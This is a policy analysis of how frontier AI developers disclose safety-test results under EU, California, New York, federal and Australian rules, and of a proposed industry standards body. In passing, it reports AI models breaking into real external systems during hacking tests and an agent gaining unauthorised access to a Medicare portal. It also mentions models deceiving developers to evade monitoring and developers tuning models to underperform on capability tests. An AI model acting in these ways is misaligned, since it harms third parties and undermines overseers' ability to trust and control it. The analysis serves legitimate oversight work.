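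Testers that work with several companies also become attractive targets for thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

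The tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models had no cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests, and their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Relying on one tester made comparison easier but allowed one partner's mistake to affect several tests. UK AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

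Anthropic found the fourth case because it was preparing to share records with an outside body. It had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

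## Disclosing to governments and the public under legal duties

A company can usually change or withdraw the terms on which outside testers work. A legal duty removes that choice for the company and its competitors at the same time. The EU now imposes such duties on developers of the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three US states, California, New York and Illinois, with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

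CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. But a framework explains how a company intends to test, not what it found. Comparing two companies therefore also requires knowing what each must disclose about its assessments, who sees the full version, what it may redact and on what grounds, and whether the law requires a common method.

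### The EU: a full report for the regulator

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

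The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days after that deadline, with an interim version in the meantime. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to systemic risk. It must also describe the tasks, the scoring and how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and compare the scores with human baselines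 where these exist.

The company must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Under STREAM, the voluntary reporting standard, the company only needs to provide a sample question and answer, which it can choose. Random sampling makes it harder to show only favorable examples, and the samples may reveal a grading error or a low-effort prompt that a summary would omit.

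The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. Article 78 of the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. A company has to publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't require it to list or explain what it removed.

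Article 55 calls for evaluations under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act doesn't name any. The Code sets only general principles, such as that evaluations should be rigorous and reproducible, and that elicitation should match what a realistic attacker could achieve. Two companies can follow these principles and still use different tests.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Office could use this power to run the same test on two companies' models, though competitors and customers would benefit only if it published the results.

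### California: a public summary

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and, whenever they deploy a new frontier model, a transparency report. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the transparency report. Giving a model to outside testers doesn't count as deployment, so a company can have an unannounced model tested before release without having to reveal it. Offering the model to a small group of vetted customers does appear to count as deployment.

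The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The reporting duty therefore covers a test of bioweapons knowledge, but usually not a test of how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

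California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The state does not require companies to file the complete assessment of a released model with anyone.

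SB 53 allows a company to redact its published documents when this is necessary for one of five reasons:

- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect national security
- to comply with another law

A company may not redact information merely because it fears embarrassment or a lawsuit. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concerns behind the redaction permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

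Martinez (2025) points out that the redaction rule covers only published documents. Developers often hold information from suppliers and outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements, and the rule gives them no explicit right to redact it from what they send to the state. This is probably manageable because the state receives only summaries. Even so, a company hiring an outside tester should include an exception for legally required disclosures in the contract.

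SB 53 doesn't require a common method. The legislature calls for "standardized" reporting in its findings, but the binding sections contain no template. A company only has to describe how it approaches national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The law encourages but doesn't require disclosures that match best practice, so a company can ignore STREAM and still comply.

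### Who checks California's reports?

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a violation of SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. No penalty case appears to have become public by early December 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the Attorney General has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

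SB 53 does make the second of these sources more useful. It protects employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. An employee who has seen a test's full results could therefore alert the Attorney General to a misleading summary, while someone who has read only the summary would have little evidence that it was misleading.

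Incident reports under California's AI safety law cover less than many people expected. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to OpenAI's hacking incident this year. The definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The state may therefore have no record of a model that breaks out of a hacking test and enters a stranger's computers, although other developers would want to check their own tests for the same fault.

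*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the general approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management, gives public bodies a role in checking their claims, and is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The report accepts that California still needs stronger evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

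The evidence will be less useful for this purpose if each company reports in its own way. A legislator who reads ten transparency reports will learn what each company chose to summarise, but may not be able to tell which model is most dangerous. A California bill introduced on 7 December, AB 1, would change SB 53, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says it would bring the law closer to what it should have been from the start.

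### New York: similar rules and a new office

New York finalized its RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The transparency section of the New York State Senate text begins with a duty to write, follow and publish a safety framework, worded much like the one in SB 53.

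The redaction rule is also nearly identical. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company can redact published documents on the same five grounds. It must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted information for five years. A company can therefore use one set of redactions for both states.

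New York differs more in how it will supervise companies. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the required costs. The office decides the statement's form and required contents, and companies must renew the statement every two years.

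New York could use these powers to make companies' reports easier to compare, for example by asking every developer for the version tested, the state of its safeguards and the number of attempts, but it may not. Companies must renew the statement when ownership of a model changes, which suggests it may work more like a business registration than a report on test results.

### One elicitation method under two laws

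The EU's and California's approaches differ most clearly over details that a company has good reason to hide. Suppose a company tests whether its new model can break into computer networks. With ordinary prompts, the model completes 40% of the tasks. After two weeks of work, the testers find a set of prompts and a memory tool that raise the score to 70%. The company is willing to publish the 70% score but not the method, which would help attackers and might help a competitor improve its coding product.

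In the EU, the Model Report must describe how the testers elicited the model's abilities. The company might try to keep this description vague, but the five random samples would normally include the prompts. An official at the AI Office could then read a second company's report, notice that its testers had stopped at ordinary prompts, and ask whether its score of 45% was the model's limit. The public summary could leave out the method for security and commercial reasons. It might also leave out the 70%, since the Code requires only a high-level description of results.

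In California, the transparency report has to summarise the assessment and its result. A company could describe its method only as "custom prompts and tools". This is arguably a summary rather than a redaction, so the company would have no duty to explain the omission or keep the missing text for five years. A company that published its full test report with the prompts blacked out would have both duties, even though it had disclosed more.

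No California official would automatically see the method either. The Attorney General could seek it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

A company can correct this imbalance in its own reports by treating an important omission like a redaction. In this example, one sentence would be enough: "We have withheld the prompts that raised the score from 40% to 70% because they would help attackers." If the AI Office has received the method, the company can also say so, though that statement wouldn't count as an attestation.

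### What the published reports allow readers to compare

System cards can serve as the transparency reports required by California's SB 53, so the cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 are a fair guide to what the law produces. Both companies report results on the VCT, the virology test, but they used their own set-ups and compared their scores with different expert thresholds. Readers can learn that both models outperform most virologists on these questions, but not which model is better at virology. SB 53 would not require either company to change its method or threshold.

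The number of redactions in these documents is a poor measure of how much companies withhold, because a summary can omit a fact without marking the omission. The best public evidence comes from METR's voluntary review of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, where METR disclosed that the company had redacted the majority of the most informative evidence. The EU's Model Reports may contain far more detail, but they are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much of each one reaches the public summary.

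A better check is whether the report gives facts such as the version tested, the state of the safeguards, the number of attempts and the human baseline. Disclosing these would not normally reveal a trade secret or endanger the public, so if a report omits them, the redaction rule is unlikely to be the reason.

### The federal position: promises with dates

The United States has no federal law that imposes these duties on AI developers. Instead, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump in September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. The companies' four-point plan, described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, includes internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, independent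 audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The commitment originally had no dates. In early December, the companies agreed on some with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

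| Deadline | Steps each company has promised to take |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance |

A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Each company also appears free to choose its own auditor. Six auditors could use six different methods, which would make the companies' results no easier to compare than before. The internal standards due in January have the same weakness, because each company sets its own.

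How useful the audits are will depend mainly on the access and editing rights in each contract. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them, a technical problem that even a well-placed auditor will face.

In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies disclose only what they choose to when transparency is voluntary. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for the government, instead of the companies, to set binding safety standards.

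### Three bills and three ways to organise testing

Three proposals before Congress would achieve much of what the coalition wants. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ mainly in who would run the tests and how much power the regulator would have.

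| Proposal | Who would test | How the government would control models | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release | Most measures would start only after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before each release | Different organisations might test differently |
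| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would probably make results most comparable, because one government body would test every company's models, including those used only internally. It would also let CAISI, the government's existing testing body, limit how quickly a developer's capabilities grow. A test that triggers such a limit would have to treat companies equally, so the bill would greatly increase pressure for a common method.

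Under the other two bills, customers could compare verification organisations' reports if the regulator gave every organisation the same tasks, elicitation budget and grading rules. If the regulator only certified the organisations and let them set their own methods, companies might choose the most lenient one.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not apply until the middle of 2028. The bill's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but these don't require companies to file routine reports. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session opens in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

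Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the original version of the FRONTIER Act, which combined model cards, independent audits and incident reports with a uniform national standard. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, explained that the bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The politics have since changed, and none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

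A single national standard would have made reports easier to write and compare. But it would have prevented states from requiring more, and the September coalition warned Congress against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Congress could get much of the benefit without replacing state laws by creating a common federal form that states could choose to accept, much as California already accepts a system card.

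Australia plans to legislate as well. Its government announced six duties for frontier developers on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, companies would have to:

- maintain security controls
- identify and manage serious risks
- submit their models to independent evaluation
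- report significant incidents quickly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- update their practices as standards change

A new regulator would be able to impose penalties. The government expects to introduce the legislation in early 2027 and has not yet published a bill, so the rules on redaction and test methods are still undecided.

### Does binding every company solve the problem?

If only one company shares its assessment details, its competitors gain information without giving any in return. A law can remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to share at the same time, without raising the antitrust problems of a private agreement.

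This argument is sound, but it applies only to the disclosure that the law specifies. California requires only a summary, so a company that publishes a detailed account of its elicitation shares more than its competitors have to, and companies still have the old incentive to withhold that detail. The EU comes closer to solving the problem because every signatory has to give the AI Office the same kinds of detail. But the disclosure goes to a regulator, so companies learn little about how their competitors test.

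The penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. Every company that can be fined under SB 53 has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. California's fines may still have some effect, because a lawsuit by the Attorney General would also bring bad publicity and might expose the withheld documents.

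Companies object that these duties are expensive, that regulators may leak what they receive, and that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Cost is the weakest of these objections for large developers, because they already write long system cards and can reuse most of that material in every filing. Incident reports are harder because the deadlines differ. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours, and the EU's Code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. A company can always work to the shortest deadline, but its first report will then contain more guesses.

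The risk of leaks grows with the amount of detail a regulator holds. California's Office of Emergency Services holds only summaries and must restrict its reports to staff who need them. The AI Office may hold unredacted elicitation methods from several leading developers, so a single break-in there could reveal more than an attack on any one company.

Officials can also take what they know to a new job. People move easily between policy work and AI companies. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Neither read companies' confidential filings for that report, but an official who had read five developers' methods would be valuable to a sixth. Regulators could reduce both risks by reading the most sensitive material on the company's own systems and requiring officials to wait before joining a developer.

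The trade-secret objection is stronger against some rules than others. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that it is better not to require developers to disclose confidential information at all than to make them justify their redactions. A justification can reveal confidential information, for example by mentioning an unannounced tool. But California requires developers to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for it permits, so a company can describe the tool in general terms.

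The objection is stronger against publishing exact prompts or test questions, and neither California nor the EU requires that. Both could require more public detail without revealing trade secrets. If every public summary had to give the model version, the state of the safeguards, the number of attempts and the human baseline, readers could at least see which scores they should not compare.

The table compares the rules that companies face now, or will face soon:

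| Rules | What companies must disclose about assessments | Who sees the full version | What they may redact | Common method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Results, tasks, scoring, elicitation and random samples to the AI Office; a summary to the public where necessary | The AI Office, under a duty of confidentiality | From the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires; from the public summary, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | No; the Act refers to standardised protocols but doesn't name any |
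| California's SB 53 | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results; confidential summaries on internal use | Often only the company | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws, with an explanation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement | Depends partly on the new office's rules | The same grounds as California, with an explanation | No, though the new office can make rules |
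| Joint Commitment and SI Force deadlines | No reported duty to publish results | The auditor, as far as its contract allows | Up to each company and its auditor | No |
| Australia's plan | Published frameworks and independent evaluation | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

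## Setting one assessment standard for the whole industry

None of the laws described above tells developers exactly which test to run or how to run it. A standards body could specify both. In September 2026, news reports described plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to create their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would write common rules for testing the most capable models, but the companies don't appear to have launched it by early December.

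### What a standards body has to decide

The standards body first needs a rule for which models it covers. The EU and California base their rules on the amount of computing used in training. The body could use test scores instead, which would catch a model that was trained with little computing but turned out to be dangerous. But a developer would then have to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it, and a half-hearted test could keep the model's score below the threshold. The rule therefore has to specify who runs the qualifying test and with what tools.

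The choice of tests determines which dangers the standard can detect. If the body tests only for hacking and bioweapons knowledge, it will learn little about whether a model deceives its users. For each test, the body also has to specify the harness, the number of attempts and the elicitation effort, or the results will be no easier to compare than they are now.

Developers, the standards body or outside auditors could run the tests. Developers can test an unreleased model without giving anyone else access to it, but they can also choose how thoroughly to test. The standards body would need computing power, specialist staff and early access to models. If outside auditors run the tests, the body has to certify them, check their work and drop those who are too lenient.

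The body must decide what to publish about each model, since a customer learns very little from a bare "pass". It should also publish the standard itself, because developers can't prepare for requirements they can't read. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported in August on complaints about the US government's secrecy.

Finally, the body needs a rule for failures. Unlike a car that does badly in a crash test, a model that answers every virology question correctly has no fault for engineers to fix. The danger depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work. A sensible rule would tie each result to an action, such as stricter biology filters above a certain score, and let the developer appeal.

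### From Hassabis's essay to a private authority

On 25 June 2026, Google proposed an independent organisation, with industry backing and federal oversight, to set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker (2026), described the proposal in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, added much more detail on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under his plan, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. Developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal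 agencies and national laboratories would help with the tests related to national security.

Hassabis expects the body to develop its first tests in consultation with the companies and later to write secret ones without them. Once the process had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The essay doesn't explain who would decide when that point had been reached. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical case for starting with volunteers but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules.

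Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to start work quickly, ideally before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). His rivals praised the essay but had different institutions in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the three plans. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a US-led international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In June, OpenAI had also proposed strengthening CAISI, the government's existing testing body (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The companies agreed that outsiders should test their models but disagreed about who should have final authority.

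For a few weeks, the US government seemed ready to take part. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a self-regulatory body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

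According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. A body without federal oversight was therefore the companies' fallback.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's 12 September call for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days after the call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's name and most of the details come from unnamed sources who spoke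 to The Information later that month.

李 lists four planned functions:

- supporting tests by outside bodies before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- accrediting auditors and auditing organisations

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. Membership was also undecided. The group didn't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, though their models could come under the standards later if they reached the threshold.

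The group was still discussing who would lead SAFA. Its possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. According to 李, the group had not formally approached everyone on its list. Both have relevant experience, but METR might seek accreditation from SAFA, and Christiano has a formal tie to one of the companies behind it. Few people with the right expertise lack such ties, so SAFA will need rules about when its advisers must step aside.

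The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No charter, membership list or test appears to be public yet, so the plan may have changed since September.

### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

Hassabis and the companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by members' fees, that makes and enforces rules for Wall Street. FINRA also licenses people who work in securities and watches the markets for manipulation.

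FINRA's authority comes from the law. Almost every US firm that sells securities to the public has to join, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members. An expelled firm generally can't stay in that business. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. Under SAFA as described so far, a developer that quarrelled with the organization could leave and keep selling the same model.

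| | Hassabis's essay | SAFA, as reported in September | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | Volunteers at first; later, developers of any frontier model deployed in the US | Undecided | Almost every US firm that sells securities to the public |
| **Who tests or inspects** | The body, with government help and outside auditors | Outside testers; SAFA's own role is undecided | FINRA's own examiners |
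| **What follows a failure** | Nothing specified at first; later, no US deployment | Not announced | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| **Who supervises the body** | The federal government | No government body | The SEC |
| **Who pays** | Mostly the industry | Not announced | Member firms |

Compulsory membership also protects FINRA's income, because none of its more than 3,000 member firms can stop paying and carry on as before. If three companies split SAFA's costs equally, any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest that companies sign multi-year agreements covering both funding and model access, so that they can't quietly withdraw either.

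Federal supervision could also have solved part of SAFA's antitrust problem. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the fixed commissions charged by members of the exchange, because Congress had given the SEC the power to review them. SAFA would have no such supervisor, so an agreement to keep failing models off the market would carry the same antitrust risk for its members as for any other competitors. It would be safer for SAFA to publish the failure, but the company could still release the model.

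FINRA still has critics despite its powers. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting studied the first year in which FINRA could label a high-risk firm "restricted". FINRA labelled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has a reason to look for lapses, but it used public information that others can check.

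These complaints suggest that a body funded by the companies it polices may be too lenient even when the law requires those companies to obey it. SAFA would also be tempted to be lenient, and it would have no regulator to correct it. Its supporters can reply that a private body could start sooner and change its tests faster than a government agency, and that the government had already failed to agree on an alternative. These are good reasons to let SAFA write tests, but not to rely on it to punish the companies that fund it.

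### What the official standards bodies have produced

The US government already has a technical standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. NIST published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models in January 2026. Both documents are voluntary. They can help a company plan a test, but the company still chooses its own questions, tools and passing score.

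CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reports. The administration had replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic. That July, the government was also negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). Companies therefore had reason to be unsure which part of the government would eventually set the rules.

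The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and its sister organisation, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how risks are handled. An auditor can certify that a company follows it, but two certified companies could still use entirely different tests for bioweapons knowledge. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* and found both similarities and differences.

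ISO standards usually take about three years to write because so many countries have to agree. A model that was the best when the work began would be long out of date by the end. This pace suits rules about record-keeping and responsibility much better than a list of test questions. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, point to considerable ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should be in charge.

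European standards are late even for less advanced systems. In 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline and later aimed to finish the main ones by the end of 2026. These standards mostly concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and wouldn't settle how to test a frontier model for hacking ability. The AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on the Code of Practice until a suitable European standard exists, and none appears to exist yet.

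OpenAI says that the Appia Foundation will translate international standards into assessment criteria that third parties can apply. An auditor could use these criteria to check whether a company documented its elicitation properly. Companies would still need to use the same test for their scores to be comparable.

Other recent agreements are broader and weaker. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, so two companies could respond in opposite ways to the same alarming result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't.

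Companies evidently find it easier to agree on principles than on a test that some of them might fail. Google did sign the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. LaCasse reported the commitments on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Who writes the exam and who can afford it

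If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write the test for their own models, they could choose tasks those models handle well or set a passing score they can easily meet. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding of evaluators to the way banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. The Straits Times reports that the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

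The companies can answer that each of them already designs its own tests, usually in private. Three rivals working together at least have a reason to stop one another from choosing tasks that favor their own systems. They also employ many of the people who know how to build these tests.

Rivalry protects the members from one another, but they could still leave the public with a test that is too easy for all three, because none of them benefits from a threshold that would delay its next model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want money from outside the industry to pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay only for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, the non-profit behind AILuminate. In ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, a government regulator would set the standards with advice from industry, and could never lower them below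 a level already set.

Smaller developers have a different complaint, that the rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier threshold, which answers most of this objection. A start-up that builds a customer-service chatbot would have nothing to submit. But a small company that reached the frontier would have to pay for tests and might lose a month of sales. Running ARC-AGI-3 on a single model has cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full safety assessment would include many more tests. The body could charge developers according to their revenue, as FINRA partly does.

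An industry-wide standard is harder for open-weight developers to meet. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so testers should assume that the safeguards are off. If a closed model can pass because of its filters, an open model with the same abilities will face a stricter standard. That difference is justified when the danger is great, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Open-weight developers should still have a say in how strict the standard is. Hassabis would give open-source representatives a place on the board, but it isn't clear whether SAFA would.

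A national body could also struggle to win acceptance abroad. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards, and would reserve seats for them. Kahn notes that many countries already rely heavily on American decisions about drug safety, so a strict enough standard could spread. But it wouldn't cover a model that a government built for its own military and never sold.

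### Can a common test keep up with the models?

A standard can also preserve bad methods. Nguyen and colleagues argue that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, because benchmarks soon become too easy for models and many results have unreported uncertainty. On virology questions, for example, beating human experts no longer distinguishes one leading model from another.

Hassabis proposes revising the tests often, perhaps every three months at first. This keeps them useful but makes it harder to compare models over time. Suppose last year's model scored 80% on a test that the body has since replaced, and this year's model scores 60% on the replacement. These scores don't show which model is better. If the body also runs the replacement on last year's model, and that model scores 45%, then the new model is better on the same test. The body therefore needs lasting access to older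 models, which developers often withdraw.

Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a company's testing process and continuous monitoring than a single result. They also want the body to state plainly that its early findings are provisional. Certifying the process keeps a bad test from becoming permanent, but like ISO certification, it doesn't make scores comparable.

Once a common test matters, companies will train for it, and a test of dangerous abilities may give them a reason to train for low scores. A developer could make a model look safe by teaching it to do badly on the kinds of virology questions in the test, even though the model could still help someone with similar laboratory work.

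Secret questions make it harder for developers to tune a model to the test, especially if the assessment body changes them regularly. The body can also check for tuning. Suppose a model scores 20% on the usual questions and 50% on a fresh set that other models find equally hard. The developer has probably trained the model on something very close to the usual test, and the 50% is the better guide to how dangerous the model is. Secret questions need strong protection, though. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

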